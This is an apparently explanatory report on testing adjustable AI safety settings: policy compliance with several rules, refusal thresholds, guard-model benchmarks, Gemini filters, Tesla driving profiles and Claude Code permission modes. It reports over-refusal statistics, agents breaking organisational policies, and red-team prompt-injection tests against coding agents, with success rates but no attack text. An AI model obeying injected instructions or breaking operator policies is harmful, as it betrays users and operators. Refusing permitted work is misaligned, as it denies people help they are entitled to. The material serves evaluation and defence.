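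Real requests often involve more than one rule. In *Beyond Single-Policy*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how models handle such requests using COPAL, a set of 30 invented companies with 882 rules between them. One rule might let a chatbot describe products while another forbids personal medical advice. A customer with diabetes who asks which lunch to buy should get the product information without the medical advice. The researchers compared five models' responses to 900 such requests with their responses to simpler versions that each involved a single rule.

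The models broke a single rule in 2.4% to 4.2% of cases, but got 15.9% to 49.3% of the combined requests wrong. If mistakes on separate rules were independent, three rules with an error rate of 4.2% each would produce errors in about 12% of responses. Length doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the longest quarter of the combined requests had nearly the same error rate as the shortest. Usually the models handled one part of the request correctly and the other incorrectly, for example by withholding the permitted information along with the forbidden advice.

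Across nine models the average error was 33.1%, and GPT-5.5 did best with 15.9%. Most models did worst when the chatbot had to check a condition before giving information. These percentages don't predict how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use, since the researchers designed the requests to expose conflicts between rules. However, 47.6% of 1,000 real cases from deployed chatbots involved more than one rule, and these were about three times as likely to go wrong.

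Agents, which take actions as well as write text, may also lack the facts they need to apply a written policy. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tasks in which agents broke an organisation's rules in 95.3% of risky cases when nobody had told them the rules. Adding the rules to the system prompt reduced this to 40.7%, but the agents still lacked some of the relevant facts. The effect varied widely between models, with violations in 85% of cases for GPT-5.4 nano and 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Similarly, a delivery robot that understands the policy "keep well clear of children" could still violate it if its camera can't tell a child from a short adult.

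### Scores that come from other models

Most of these results depend on one network judging another. The collapse of Rewards-in-Context shows what can go wrong when the same judge is used for training and testing, and Controllable Safety Alignment comes close to doing this. GPT-4o identified the risks in responses both when the researchers built the training data and in the 3,200-prompt test, so a model could have learnt how GPT-4o in particular classifies violence or privacy risks. This is less worrying because the trained model kept a large advantage in the human evaluation on CoSApien, although only one person did the rating.

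In the tests by Si and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b was one of two models that rated helpfulness, so it helped grade its own answers. Si and colleagues also left out the mixed prompts because their automatic judges couldn't rate them reliably, but partial permission is one of the things a written policy is most useful for. In COPAL, GPT-5.5 wrote the test requests and then had the lowest error rate, and one Gemini model judged another. Liu and colleagues limited the judge's freedom by listing what each response had to include and avoid, but if a list is wrong, the test counts a correct response as an error. The agent study's grading is more reliable because people reviewed all 600 records of agents working with the rules in their prompts.

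The CoSA-Score would not measure how severe a violation is even if the judge always agreed with people. A severed arm in a game scene and working instructions for identity theft both count as −1 if they are equally helpful, so two models with the same score could pose very different risks. The score also doesn't measure what someone does with the text afterwards.

### Whether a written policy can be unfamiliar

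It is usually easier to tell that a number is unfamiliar to a model than that a written policy is. A policy that permits discussion of drugs may be missing from a model's safety training, but all of its words appear many times in the model's general training data. Unseen configs had only a small effect, and PACT made use of new permissions, which suggests that this general knowledge of language helps a lot. In this sense, a new written policy is probably safer than a number the model was never trained on.

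In the COPAL results, by contrast, each rule was easy alone, but errors multiplied when several applied at once. The simulated tasks had a similar problem with rare combinations of return and cost. A written policy may be unfamiliar mostly because of how its rules combine, and there are too many combinations for any developer to try. Even a policy in ordinary wording can be hard to follow if it conflicts with habits from earlier training, as when a game studio permits violence that the model has learnt to refuse.

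It is easy to warn when a numerical setting is outside the trained range, but there is no equivalent warning for written policies, because policies with similar wording can require different behavior. For example, adding "not" to a rule barely changes the text but reverses the instruction.

At least for some policies, it is easier to test whether a stricter policy makes a model more cautious than whether the model is familiar with the policy. If one policy permits everything that another permits and more, a model under the stricter policy should never produce content that the looser one forbids. The large test for Controllable Safety Alignment happens to contain four policies that form such a series. The strictest permits no risky content, the next permits violence, the third adds discrimination and verbal abuse, and the loosest adds financial crime. Running the same prompts under all four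 would show whether each stricter policy made the model more cautious. The main results average over the policies seen in training, and each policy has its own selection of prompts, so it could go unnoticed if the model were less cautious under the stricter of two neighbouring policies.

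## Thresholds on refusal scores and content filters

Lowering the threshold on a risk score makes a system more cautious by design. The system scores each text for risk without using the user's threshold, then blocks every text that scores at or above it. By contrast, a developer has to test whether a stricter written policy makes a language model more cautious.

Write $s(x)$ for the score of text $x$, and let $B(t)$ be the set of texts that the system blocks at threshold $t$:

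$$B(t) = \{x : s(x) \ge t\}$$

For a stricter threshold $t' < t$, any text in $B(t)$ has $s(x) \ge t > t'$, so it is also in $B(t')$.

The stricter threshold therefore blocks everything the looser one blocks. The proof doesn't depend on how good the scores are or which thresholds the developer tried, so it covers thresholds nobody has used before. But it requires the texts and their scores to stay the same when the threshold changes.

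Accuracy has no such guarantee. Here are ten invented messages to a chatbot, with scores from an imaginary filter.

| Message | Score | Should the filter block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for building a bomb | 97 | Yes |
| A threat to hurt a classmate | 85 | Yes |
| "How do I kill a frozen program?" | 62 | No |
| A racist joke | 58 | Yes |
| The plot of a murder mystery | 55 | No |
| An email that tricks staff into sending their passwords | 38 | Yes |
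| A request to work out when a neighbour's house is empty | 30 | Yes |
| A question about medieval sieges | 15 | No |
| Directions to the airport | 5 | No |
| A bread recipe | 2 | No |

At a threshold of 80, the filter blocks the bomb instructions and the threat. Lowering it to 60 blocks only one more message, the harmless question about the frozen program, so users lose an answer with no gain in safety. A threshold of 25 blocks all five harmful messages, but also two harmless ones. No threshold separates the two groups, because the filter scores the harmless murder mystery higher than the harmful password email.

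A filter can also rank similar cases correctly and still have no good threshold. *MSSBench*, a test for models that read images, pairs a safe scene with an unsafe one. According to *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (2026), the small model Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher score in 88% of 600 pairs, but labelled both scenes correctly in only 40%. The best possible threshold closed only part of that gap. If one pair scores 0.2 and 0.3 and another 0.6 and 0.7, both are in the right order, but no single threshold separates the safe scene from the unsafe one in both pairs.

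### Refusal tokens

Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, built the score into the language model itself. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on responses that each began with a marker showing whether the response was a refusal or an answer. The model learns to predict the marker from the request, which gives a probability of refusal before it writes the response. If this probability is above the operator's threshold, the program inserts the refusal marker and the model continues, usually with a refusal.

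The training data included about 10,000 requests to refuse. Some were unsafe, and others were incomplete or asked for something the model couldn't do. The data also included about 1,000 borderline requests, which resemble the ones to refuse but should be answered. The test had 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 borderline ones to answer. In the table, the figure for correct refusals is an unweighted average over five types of request, and "no threshold" means the model picks the marker at random according to its probabilities.

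| Training and setting | Correct refusals | Mistaken refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No borderline examples, no threshold | 92% | 33% |
| Borderline examples, no threshold | 91% | 13% |
| Borderline examples, threshold 0.1 | 94% | 23% |
| Borderline examples and a marker for each type, no threshold | 89% | 12% |
| The same, threshold 0.1 for two types only | 92% | 12% |

Setting the threshold to 0.1 raised correct refusals by about four points and mistaken ones by almost ten. Adding borderline examples to the training data worked much better, reducing mistaken refusals by 20 points and correct ones by less than two. The examples improve the scores where they matter most, whereas adjusting the threshold only selects among the trade-offs that the existing scores allow. Separate markers for each type of request also helped, because the operator could increase refusals for only the two types that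 the model refused too rarely.

Borderline examples also kept refusals from spreading to unrelated questions. When Jain and colleagues trained a model without borderline examples to refuse questions about recent events, it began to refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. With one borderline example for each refusal, this didn't happen.

The guarantee of direction applies only to the marker, not to the text that follows it. The model answered in 29 of the 1,048 cases with a refusal marker and refused in 46 of the 323 cases with an answer marker. Many of the 29 answers were reasonable, such as those where the model said it has no opinions and then summarized the scientific consensus.

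The dial is less effective at its loosest settings. On another test, Jain and colleagues switched the refusal marker off. The model then refused 5.6% of safe prompts, down from 16.4%, but it still refused 63.5% of unsafe prompts, down from 90.5%. Training had also taught it to refuse in ordinary words, which the threshold doesn't control. An operator who needs even fewer refusals, such as one serving a team that studies dangerous content, can't get them by adjusting the threshold.

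### A benchmark with three levels of strictness

Most tests of content filters have one correct answer per text, so they can't show whether a filter still works when an operator wants a different level of strictness. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called FlexBench to measure this. It has 4,000 test items from public collections. Half are user prompts alone, and half are prompts paired with a model's response. Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers, and the level of strictness determines which tiers count as unsafe.

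| Tier | Items | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,000 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Low | 500 | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| Moderate | 500 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| High | 500 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Extreme | 500 | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A language model proposed a tier and a reason for each item, and five trained annotators checked and corrected the proposals. They then reviewed each other's work, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This process raised their speed from about 25 items an hour to 90. The annotators agreed with the model on 70% of prompts and 63% of responses. They overruled it often, but its proposed labels may still have swayed them in close cases.

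The benchmark scores filters by F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of blocked items that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe items that the filter blocks.

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the example with ten messages, a threshold of 25 has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5 in 7, or 71%, so its F1 is 83%. The table shows F1 in percent. For filters that give only a safe or unsafe verdict, Ding and colleagues used the probability of "unsafe" as the score. They used 400 separate examples to choose a new threshold for each level of strictness. GPT-5 has no such threshold, so they gave it written instructions.

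| Filter | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| FlexGuard, default thresholds | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
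| FlexGuard, tuned thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 on prompts fell by 19.2%, from 83.0 at the strict level to 67.1 at the loose level, even with a new threshold for each. Part of this fall comes from the test, because half the items are unsafe at the strict level and only a quarter at the loose level, which lowers F1 by itself. A filter that catches 80% of unsafe items and wrongly blocks 20% of safe ones at both levels would see its F1 fall from 80 to 67, or by 17%.

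The results on responses are better evidence of a real weakness. Qwen3Guard did worst on responses at the strict level, where the mix of items should have helped it, and scored only 2.5 points more than a filter that blocks everything. It seems to have had trouble telling low-risk responses from benign ones. Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) had already warned in *BingoGuard* that existing filters may miss lower-risk outputs.

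GPT-5's F1 varied by a little over 8% between its best and worst levels, but this is weak evidence of how well it follows instructions. The instructions printed in the paper are identical for the strict and moderate levels on prompts, and for the moderate and loose levels on responses. If Ding and colleagues used them as printed, GPT-5 was given no indication of the change between those levels.

The tuning is also questionable for some of the other filters. On responses at the moderate level, WildGuard scored 77.5 with its default verdicts and 54.5 after tuning, which is exactly the score for blocking everything. A search for the best threshold shouldn't score 23 points below the default. Qwen3Guard's results on prompts look more reliable, because its built-in strict and loose modes scored within half a point of the tuned thresholds at the matching levels.

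### Why yes-or-no labels are a poor guide to severity

A filter trained on yes-or-no labels is given the same label, "unsafe", for a mild insult and a bomb recipe. The penalty for each is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the filter gave to that label, so training pushes both probabilities towards 1. The resulting score is the filter's estimate of the probability that a text is unsafe, regardless of how severe the harm is. A mild insult that clearly counts as unsafe can score 0.99, while a text that may or may not describe a murder plan scores 0.6. If an operator loosens the threshold to 0.7, the filter lets through the possible murder plan and still blocks the insult.

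The dial may also have almost no range if a filter's probabilities cluster at the extremes. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a filter that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Of its scores, 99.8% were at zero or one, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would change almost nothing. When Na limited the filter to blocking 1% of harmless texts, it kept about a tenth of its recall.

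Yes-or-no labels don't always cause this. Na's own filter learnt from such labels without writing out any reasoning, and its probabilities differed from its actual accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points on average. Still, a filter can accurately estimate how likely a text is to be unsafe without having learnt anything about how bad it is.

### How FlexGuard learns a score

Ding and colleagues' filter, FlexGuard, scores the severity of each text from 0 to 100. They built it from Qwen3-8B, an open language model, and public data with yes-or-no labels.

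1. **Score.** A stronger model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, scores each training text using detailed written criteria. Each severity tier covers about 20 points.
2. **Correct.** A program squeezes the scores of texts with a "safe" label into the range from 0 to 40, and those with an "unsafe" label into the range from 40 to 100. A score of 50 becomes 20 for a safe text and 70 for an unsafe one.
3. **Imitate.** FlexGuard learns to write similar reasoning, followed by a risk category and a score.
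4. **Reinforce.** It then scores texts by itself and earns a reward for coming close:

$$2 - \frac{4\,|\hat r - r|}{\max(r,\,100 - r)}$$

Here $r$ is the target and $\hat r$ is FlexGuard's score. With a target of 70, FlexGuard gets about 1.4 points for a score of 60 and −2 for a score of 0. It gains another point for choosing the right risk category and loses one for choosing a wrong category.

A comparison with simpler versions supports the argument about yes-or-no labels. Trained only on those labels, the model averaged 64.3 on prompts across the three levels. Another version was trained on random scores, mostly low for safe texts and mostly high for unsafe ones, which gave it a continuous scale but no information about severity. It averaged 64.6. Training on the corrected scores from Doubao raised the average to 77.9, and the last step raised it to 81.8.

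Tuned FlexGuard had the highest average on both halves of the benchmark, and its score at its worst level was higher than any rival's at theirs. On prompts, it averaged 4.5 points more than the best rival, Doubao-1.8. The size of its lead on responses is less certain, because the paper reports 9.64% over GPT-5 but the detailed scores of 80.3 and 77.4 give 3.7%. Qwen3Guard in its built-in loose mode averaged 77.8 without tuning, compared with 78.7 for FlexGuard with default thresholds.

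The way FlexBench was made may also have favoured FlexGuard. One model proposed FlexBench's severity tiers, and Doubao-1.6-Pro scored FlexGuard's training data. The reported rates of human agreement are identical for the two. If they are the same model, FlexGuard was trained on severity scores from the model that drafted the benchmark's labels.

Some errors between neighbouring levels are probably unavoidable. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trains filters for images and text on five levels of risk, reports that its best filter chose the right level 71.5% of the time and mostly erred by one level. People also agreed much less often when they compared pairs of items with close scores. So people agree least on the borderline texts, which change sides when an operator moves the threshold slightly.

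With FlexGuard, a stricter threshold can pass a text that a looser one blocked. In the experiments, FlexGuard generated its reasoning with some randomness, so the same text could get different scores. For example, a text might score 62 and be blocked at a threshold of 60, then score 52 the next day and pass at a stricter threshold of 55. A stricter threshold still makes every text more likely to be blocked. An operator who needs to rule out such reversals can remove the randomness or store each score.

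### How much local data a threshold needs

FlexGuard works without local examples. Its default thresholds of 20, 40 and 60 come from the definitions of the tiers, and tuning them on the 400 labelled examples raised the average F1 by only about 1.5 points. Most of the gain on responses came at the loose level, where F1 rose from 77.0 to 82.4. The correction step may be responsible, since it moves every unsafe text up the scale and can push a moderate one past 60. Ding and colleagues tried no other amount of data, so it is unclear whether 50 examples would have been enough.

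*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a Bangla-language filter, used 348 labelled examples to choose a threshold of 0.43 for refusing a request and a second threshold for sending uncertain cases to a human reviewer. It also has a stricter setting of 0.35 for operators who want to miss fewer unsafe requests.

An operator who wants a guarantee can calculate how much data it takes. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested a standard method for limiting false alarms. The operator collects $n$ safe texts, counts the number $k$ that a threshold would wrongly block, and picks the strictest threshold for which

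$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. With 400 safe texts and a limit of 5%, the threshold may block at most 19 of them. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 safe texts, even if the threshold blocks none. The method keeps the rate within the limit on average over possible sets of examples, so an unlucky set can still lead to a bad threshold.

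Protecting against an unlucky set of labelled examples requires far more data. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) adds a safety margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ to the measured error rate, where $n$ is the number of labelled examples that pass the threshold and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For 95% confidence, the margin is 6.8 percentage points with 400 examples, and reducing it to one point takes about 18,400 examples.

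Even with a limit on false alarms, the number of unsafe texts that get through depends on the filter's scores. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a filter trained for the task caught nearly all harmful responses, while a general-purpose filter caught less than 80% of those in conversations where people tried to provoke a model.

These calculations all assume that future texts resemble the labelled ones. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested thresholds for agents that use other software, with a limit of 2% on violations. As the detector that supplied the scores became noisier, the violation rate under one fixed threshold rose from 1.7% to 5.7%. In the paper's other tests, choosing thresholds again on new data brought violations back within the limit.

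### Compared with a conditioned policy

The network in a threshold system, unlike a conditioned policy, never receives the setting as input, so only the texts can be unfamiliar to it. A threshold of 47 works the same way whether or not anyone has used it before, and the extremes are known in advance, since the filter blocks everything at one end and almost nothing at the other. An operator can also preview a new threshold with a short program that uses the scores of last month's messages to list every message the threshold would have blocked. To preview a new setting on a conditioned policy, the operator has to run the system again at that setting.

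These advantages shrink when the system takes actions. *CORA* (2026) applies a threshold to an agent that operates a phone. It scores the risk of each proposed action and uses the same kind of formula as Schirmer and colleagues to keep the average rate of harmful actions below a level the user chooses. The guarantee depends on new actions resembling the labelled ones. But blocking an action changes what happens next, so a much stricter or looser threshold may lead the agent into situations the labelled examples don't cover.

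When a filter blocks a text, the user usually gets a refusal, which may be unhelpful but rarely hurts anyone. A moving machine may have no equally harmless alternative. If a filter blocks any move by the delivery robot with a collision score above 0.2, the robot may wait on the pavement until a group of students has passed. At 0.05, it may also stop halfway across a road because every way forward scores 0.1. The robot is then left in front of a car, even though the stricter filter has blocked every move that the looser one would have blocked in that situation, as the proof requires.

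A threshold on single moves also misses risk that builds up over a trip. If each of ten moves has a 10% chance of a near-collision, independently of the others, all ten pass a threshold of 0.2, but the chance of at least one near-collision is 65%. The filter can't choose a wider path at the start of the trip either, because it only accepts or rejects moves the policy proposes. A policy conditioned on a cost limit for the whole trip can in principle account for accumulated risk and choose the wider path, if its training data include trips that careful.

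## Products with adjustable safety and how their settings can be tested

Most products already on sale with adjustable safety have users choose from a short menu rather than enter a numerical limit on risk. The menu might set a content filter's threshold, a car's driving style or a coding agent's level of permission. It limits users to tested settings if the maker has tested every option. Makers describe the options in some detail but publish little about the risk of each one.

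### Gemini's content filters

Google's Gemini language models come with filters like those in the previous section. Classifiers outside the model rate each prompt and response, and app developers set the thresholds. Google's developer guide *Safety settings* lists five adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get past the filters). Each has four settings. "Block few" stops content with a high probability of being unsafe, "block some" adds medium probability, "block most" adds low probability, and "off" stops nothing.

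For Gemini 2.5 and later models, the filters are off by default because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. A model can still refuse a request when a filter is off. Google's *Safety and content filters*, a guide for cloud customers, describes the filters as a barrier that doesn't directly influence the model's behaviour.

Some protections stay on at every setting. Google always blocks content that endangers children. Its guide for mobile and web apps, *Understand and configure safety settings*, also lists built-in protections against cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, and a fixed filter for responses that could expose sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers.

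The thresholds in the first guide are based on the probability of harm, not its severity. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence may have a higher probability of being unsafe, although many people would consider the second worse. The "block few" setting could therefore block the first and allow the second, the same problem that filters trained on yes-or-no labels have.

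Cloud customers get a different rule by default. Their filter blocks a text if either its probability or its severity reaches the threshold, unless they switch to probability alone. The web console for the same service uses only probability. In Google's sample response, one text has a negligible probability of being hate speech but low severity, one level higher. At the strictest threshold, the default cloud rule would block this text and the console would let it through. A developer who tests a threshold in the console and then uses it in a program may get a stricter filter than the one they tested.

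None of the three guides gives an error rate for any threshold, so developers can't look up how much harmful content "block some" misses, but they can measure it. The BLOCK_NONE setting returns the ratings without blocking anything. Cloud customers also get scores between 0 and 1, although Google restricts which of them may use BLOCK_NONE.

### Driving styles

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. The owner's manual section *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes five speed profiles, with Sloth as the default.

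| Profile | Tesla's description |
|---|---|
| Sloth | At or below the speed limit |
| Chill | Slower lanes and few lane changes |
| Standard | Normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes |

The manual doesn't give a speed or accident rate for any profile. The car also uses posted limits, surrounding traffic, navigation data and the past driving of other Teslas, so one profile can produce different speeds on the same road. Chill's description doesn't mention the speed limit, so if a car in Chill exceeded the limit by 5 km/h, a tester couldn't tell whether it was malfunctioning.

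Tesla doesn't explain where in the system the profile acts. According to the release notes reproduced in TeslaOracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named 'Sloth'* (2025), the profile now affects behaviour more strongly, and more assertive profiles have higher top speeds. The profile could be an input to the driving network, a cap on its speed or both. If it is an input, the system is a conditioned policy and could have any of the problems found in the simulated tasks.

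An earlier version of Tesla FSD had three profiles. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Now Has Selectable Modes*, they were hard to tell apart in normal driving, but two of them let the car make illegal rolling stops, slowing at stop signs without fully stopping. A tester who only drove around town might have concluded that the dial had no effect.

In Europe, drivers set a percentage instead. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) reported in June that drivers could allow speeds up to 50% above the limit the car had detected. The car may use this allowance but doesn't constantly drive at the maximum. Traficom examined whether the approval process had sufficiently considered cars that travel exceptionally fast for the conditions because of a driver's choice. It also noted that a system based on deep learning may perform poorly in situations it wasn't trained for. This is close to the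 concern about unfamiliar settings, although Traficom did not report any test of it.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety organisation, wanted the function removed altogether, and its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on EU countries to reject it. Afonso's *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (2026) reported that in November the Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's request to lower the maximum to 10%. On an 80 km/h road, that lowers the highest possible speed from 120 to 88 km/h. EU countries may vote on the system, now called Tesla Assisted Driving, on 15 December, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

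Neither Tesla nor the regulators appear to have published accident or violation rates by setting. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla about Mad Max soon after its release and stressed that the driver is fully responsible. NHTSA was also investigating traffic violations such as running red lights. In its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asks for 33 details of each incident, including the software version and whether the driver was on a free trial, but not the speed profile. Investigators might still find the profile in the car's logs or screen recordings. To calculate a rate, they would also need the miles driven in each profile, but NHTSA asks only for miles with the system on or off.

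### Permission levels for coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Its dial determines which actions need approval. Anthropic documents several modes, including these five:

| Mode | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Plan | Explore and propose changes, but normally not edit files until the user approves the plan |
| Manual | Ask before most edits, commands and network access |
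| Accept edits | Edit files in the working folder without asking |
| Auto | Act without routine questions while a second model checks its actions |
| Bypass permissions | Do almost anything without asking |

This dial acts mostly outside the model, as a content filter does. But auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask questions, so changing the mode can change which actions the agent proposes as well as which ones are allowed.

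Anthropic has published more about behaviour by setting than Google or Tesla. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and were asked to approve commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced one command with a clearly dangerous one. The testers refused 143 of these dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier behind auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 that testers had approved and missed 6 that testers had refused. Testers also grew less careful, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

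Manual mode let through far more dangerous commands than the classifier in this experiment, though most users would probably expect it to be more cautious because a person approves each risky step. If the user is counted as part of the system, the setting changed risk in the wrong direction. However, the testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The comparison also leaves out how many safe commands each method blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocks everything would catch 100% of the dangerous ones.

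Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. The testers tried each of 72 scenarios ten times. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the coding agent Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access, and the stricter setting, automatic review, cut that to 5.83%. Against three Claude models, the average success rate was 0.09% with permissions bypassed and zero in auto mode. If each model faced all 720 attacks, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, too few to show that the setting mattered.

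### What records of use can show

Real use covers far more situations than a laboratory test, but users have reasons for the settings they choose. Suppose drivers use Mad Max mostly on motorways and Sloth mostly in cities. The accident rates below are invented.

| | Sloth | Mad Max |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million km, city | 2 | 4 |
| Accidents per million km, motorway | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share of driving in cities | 90% | 10% |
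| Accidents per million km, overall | 1.85 | 1.3 |

Mad Max is twice as dangerous on both kinds of road, yet its overall rate is lower. Separating the figures by type of road corrects the comparison in this example, but drivers also differ in skill and attention, which are harder to record.

Anthropic's analysis of real sessions has a related weakness, because its harm rates cover only sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each flagged session contained. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode could still have the higher rate across all sessions if more of its sessions were flagged. For example, if the system had flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 5,000 of 100,000 auto sessions, there would be 63 harmful manual sessions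 and 120 harmful auto ones.

Two people using Claude Code in manual mode may also have very different protection, because users can write rules that let certain commands run without an approval prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such rules, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones.

Records of use are better at showing that a setting can fail, since one well-documented accident is enough. They can also support a comparison when someone other than the user changes the setting. The European cut from 50% to 10% affects every driver who had chosen a value above 10%, so a regulator could compare the same drivers on the same roads before and after the change. Seasons and software updates would still complicate the result, but the drivers' own choices would matter much less.

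### A test for each setting

A planned test avoids self-selection by running the same cases at every setting. The procedure below would work for the delivery robot and, with small changes, for a car or an agent.

1. **Define failure.** For the robot this could be a collision, or a trip with more near-collisions than the limit. The tester also records whether the parcel arrived, because a robot that never leaves the depot has no collisions.
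2. **Measure every setting on offer.** The tester reports the achieved risk and its uncertainty separately for each setting, without averaging across them.
3. **Compare neighbours.** The tester checks direction one step at a time, because a rank correlation can miss a single reversal.
4. **Test between and beyond.** The developer supplies a list of the settings used in training or tuning. If the robot's recordings cover limits of 4 and 8 to 12, the tester adds 2, 6 and 20.
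5. **Repeat after every update.** The tester reuses the old cases to find changes and adds new ones that the developer hasn't seen.

The second step requires a sample size. If a system fails with probability $p$ on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. With a failure rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is $0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. When there are no failures, the upper limit is close to $3/n$, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and 0.01% about 30,000. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

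Testing several settings requires more trials for each one. If a tester makes five statements at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 25%. Raising the confidence for each to 99% reduces this to at most 5% and takes 459 trials per setting instead of 300.

The trials also have to be independent, and repeats of one scenario usually aren't. Zero successes in 720 attacks would put the true rate below 0.42% if every attack were independent. If the ten attempts at each scenario always had the same result, there would effectively be only 72 trials, and the upper limit would be 4.1%. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between. For the robot, 300 trips past the same quiet car park are very little evidence of how it would behave in a crowded square.

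A system can have a long test record overall and still be almost untested at some settings. In *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the regulator RDW reports more than 1,000 test runs of its own and about 24 million km driven by Dutch customers without any relevant incident. If each kilometre is treated as independent, the incident rate is below about one per 8 million km for the mix of settings that drivers used. RDW doesn't publish the distance driven at each setting, but if only 1% of it was at the highest speed allowance, the same calculation would only put the rate at that setting below about one per 80,000 km.

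Checking which of two settings fails more often usually takes more trials than showing that one setting's failure rate is low. If one setting fails 2% of the time and its neighbour 1%, a tester needs roughly 2,300 trials at each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a standard test. Using the same cases at both settings often helps, because the tester can ignore those where both settings have the same result. In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the cases where the two methods differed split 800 to 6, which made it clear which method caught more.

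An update that improves a product on average can still make some cases worse. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. A reviewer for Teslarati felt that one Tesla update had left a large gap between neighbouring speed profiles. This is only one driver's impression, but an owner couldn't tell from the profile names that such a change had happened. Google doesn't update the adjustable filters of a model it has already released, but may change them for the next model, so a developer who changes models should test the thresholds again.

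### Testing combinations of settings

Through Google's guide for apps, a developer can set four main categories to any of five levels. That makes $5^4 = 625$ combinations, and 300 trials of each would take 187,500 trials. (Two of the levels, BLOCK_NONE and OFF, both block nothing, so only 256 combinations differ in what they block.)

Testing them all is unnecessary because the filters work separately. If $B_i(t_i)$ is the set of texts that category $i$ blocks at threshold $t_i$, the whole system blocks

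$$B_1(t_1) \cup B_2(t_2) \cup B_3(t_3) \cup B_4(t_4)$$

Changing the threshold for hate speech doesn't affect which texts the harassment filter blocks, so a tester can collect the ratings for one set of texts and calculate the results for all 625 combinations of settings without running the model again. A tester who knows only each filter's error rate can still work out a range for the combined rate. If each filter wrongly blocks 1% of harmless texts, all four together wrongly block between 1% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. Testers still need to run the complete system for long conversations, because a blocked message changes what the user writes next.

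A conditioned policy with four dials has no such formula. The network receives all four values together, and the effect of one can depend on the other three. A robot might perform well in tests that raise only the weight on speed or only the weight on comfort, but take corners badly when a user raises both, because that combination may be rare in its recordings.

The tester can reduce the work without assuming that the dials are independent. With four dials of five levels each, a well-chosen set of 25 combinations includes every pair of levels on any two dials. At 300 trials each, this takes 7,500 trials instead of 187,500. The tester would find a failure that occurs whenever speed and comfort are both high, but could miss one that also requires a particular level on a third dial.

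### Steps, clamps and hard limits

A dial with fewer settings takes fewer trials to test. At 459 trials per setting, five profiles take 2,295 trials, while a speed allowance from 0 to 50% in steps of one percentage point has 51 settings and takes 23,409. The developer could test only some of the settings and assume that behaviour changes smoothly between them, but a network's behaviour may not.

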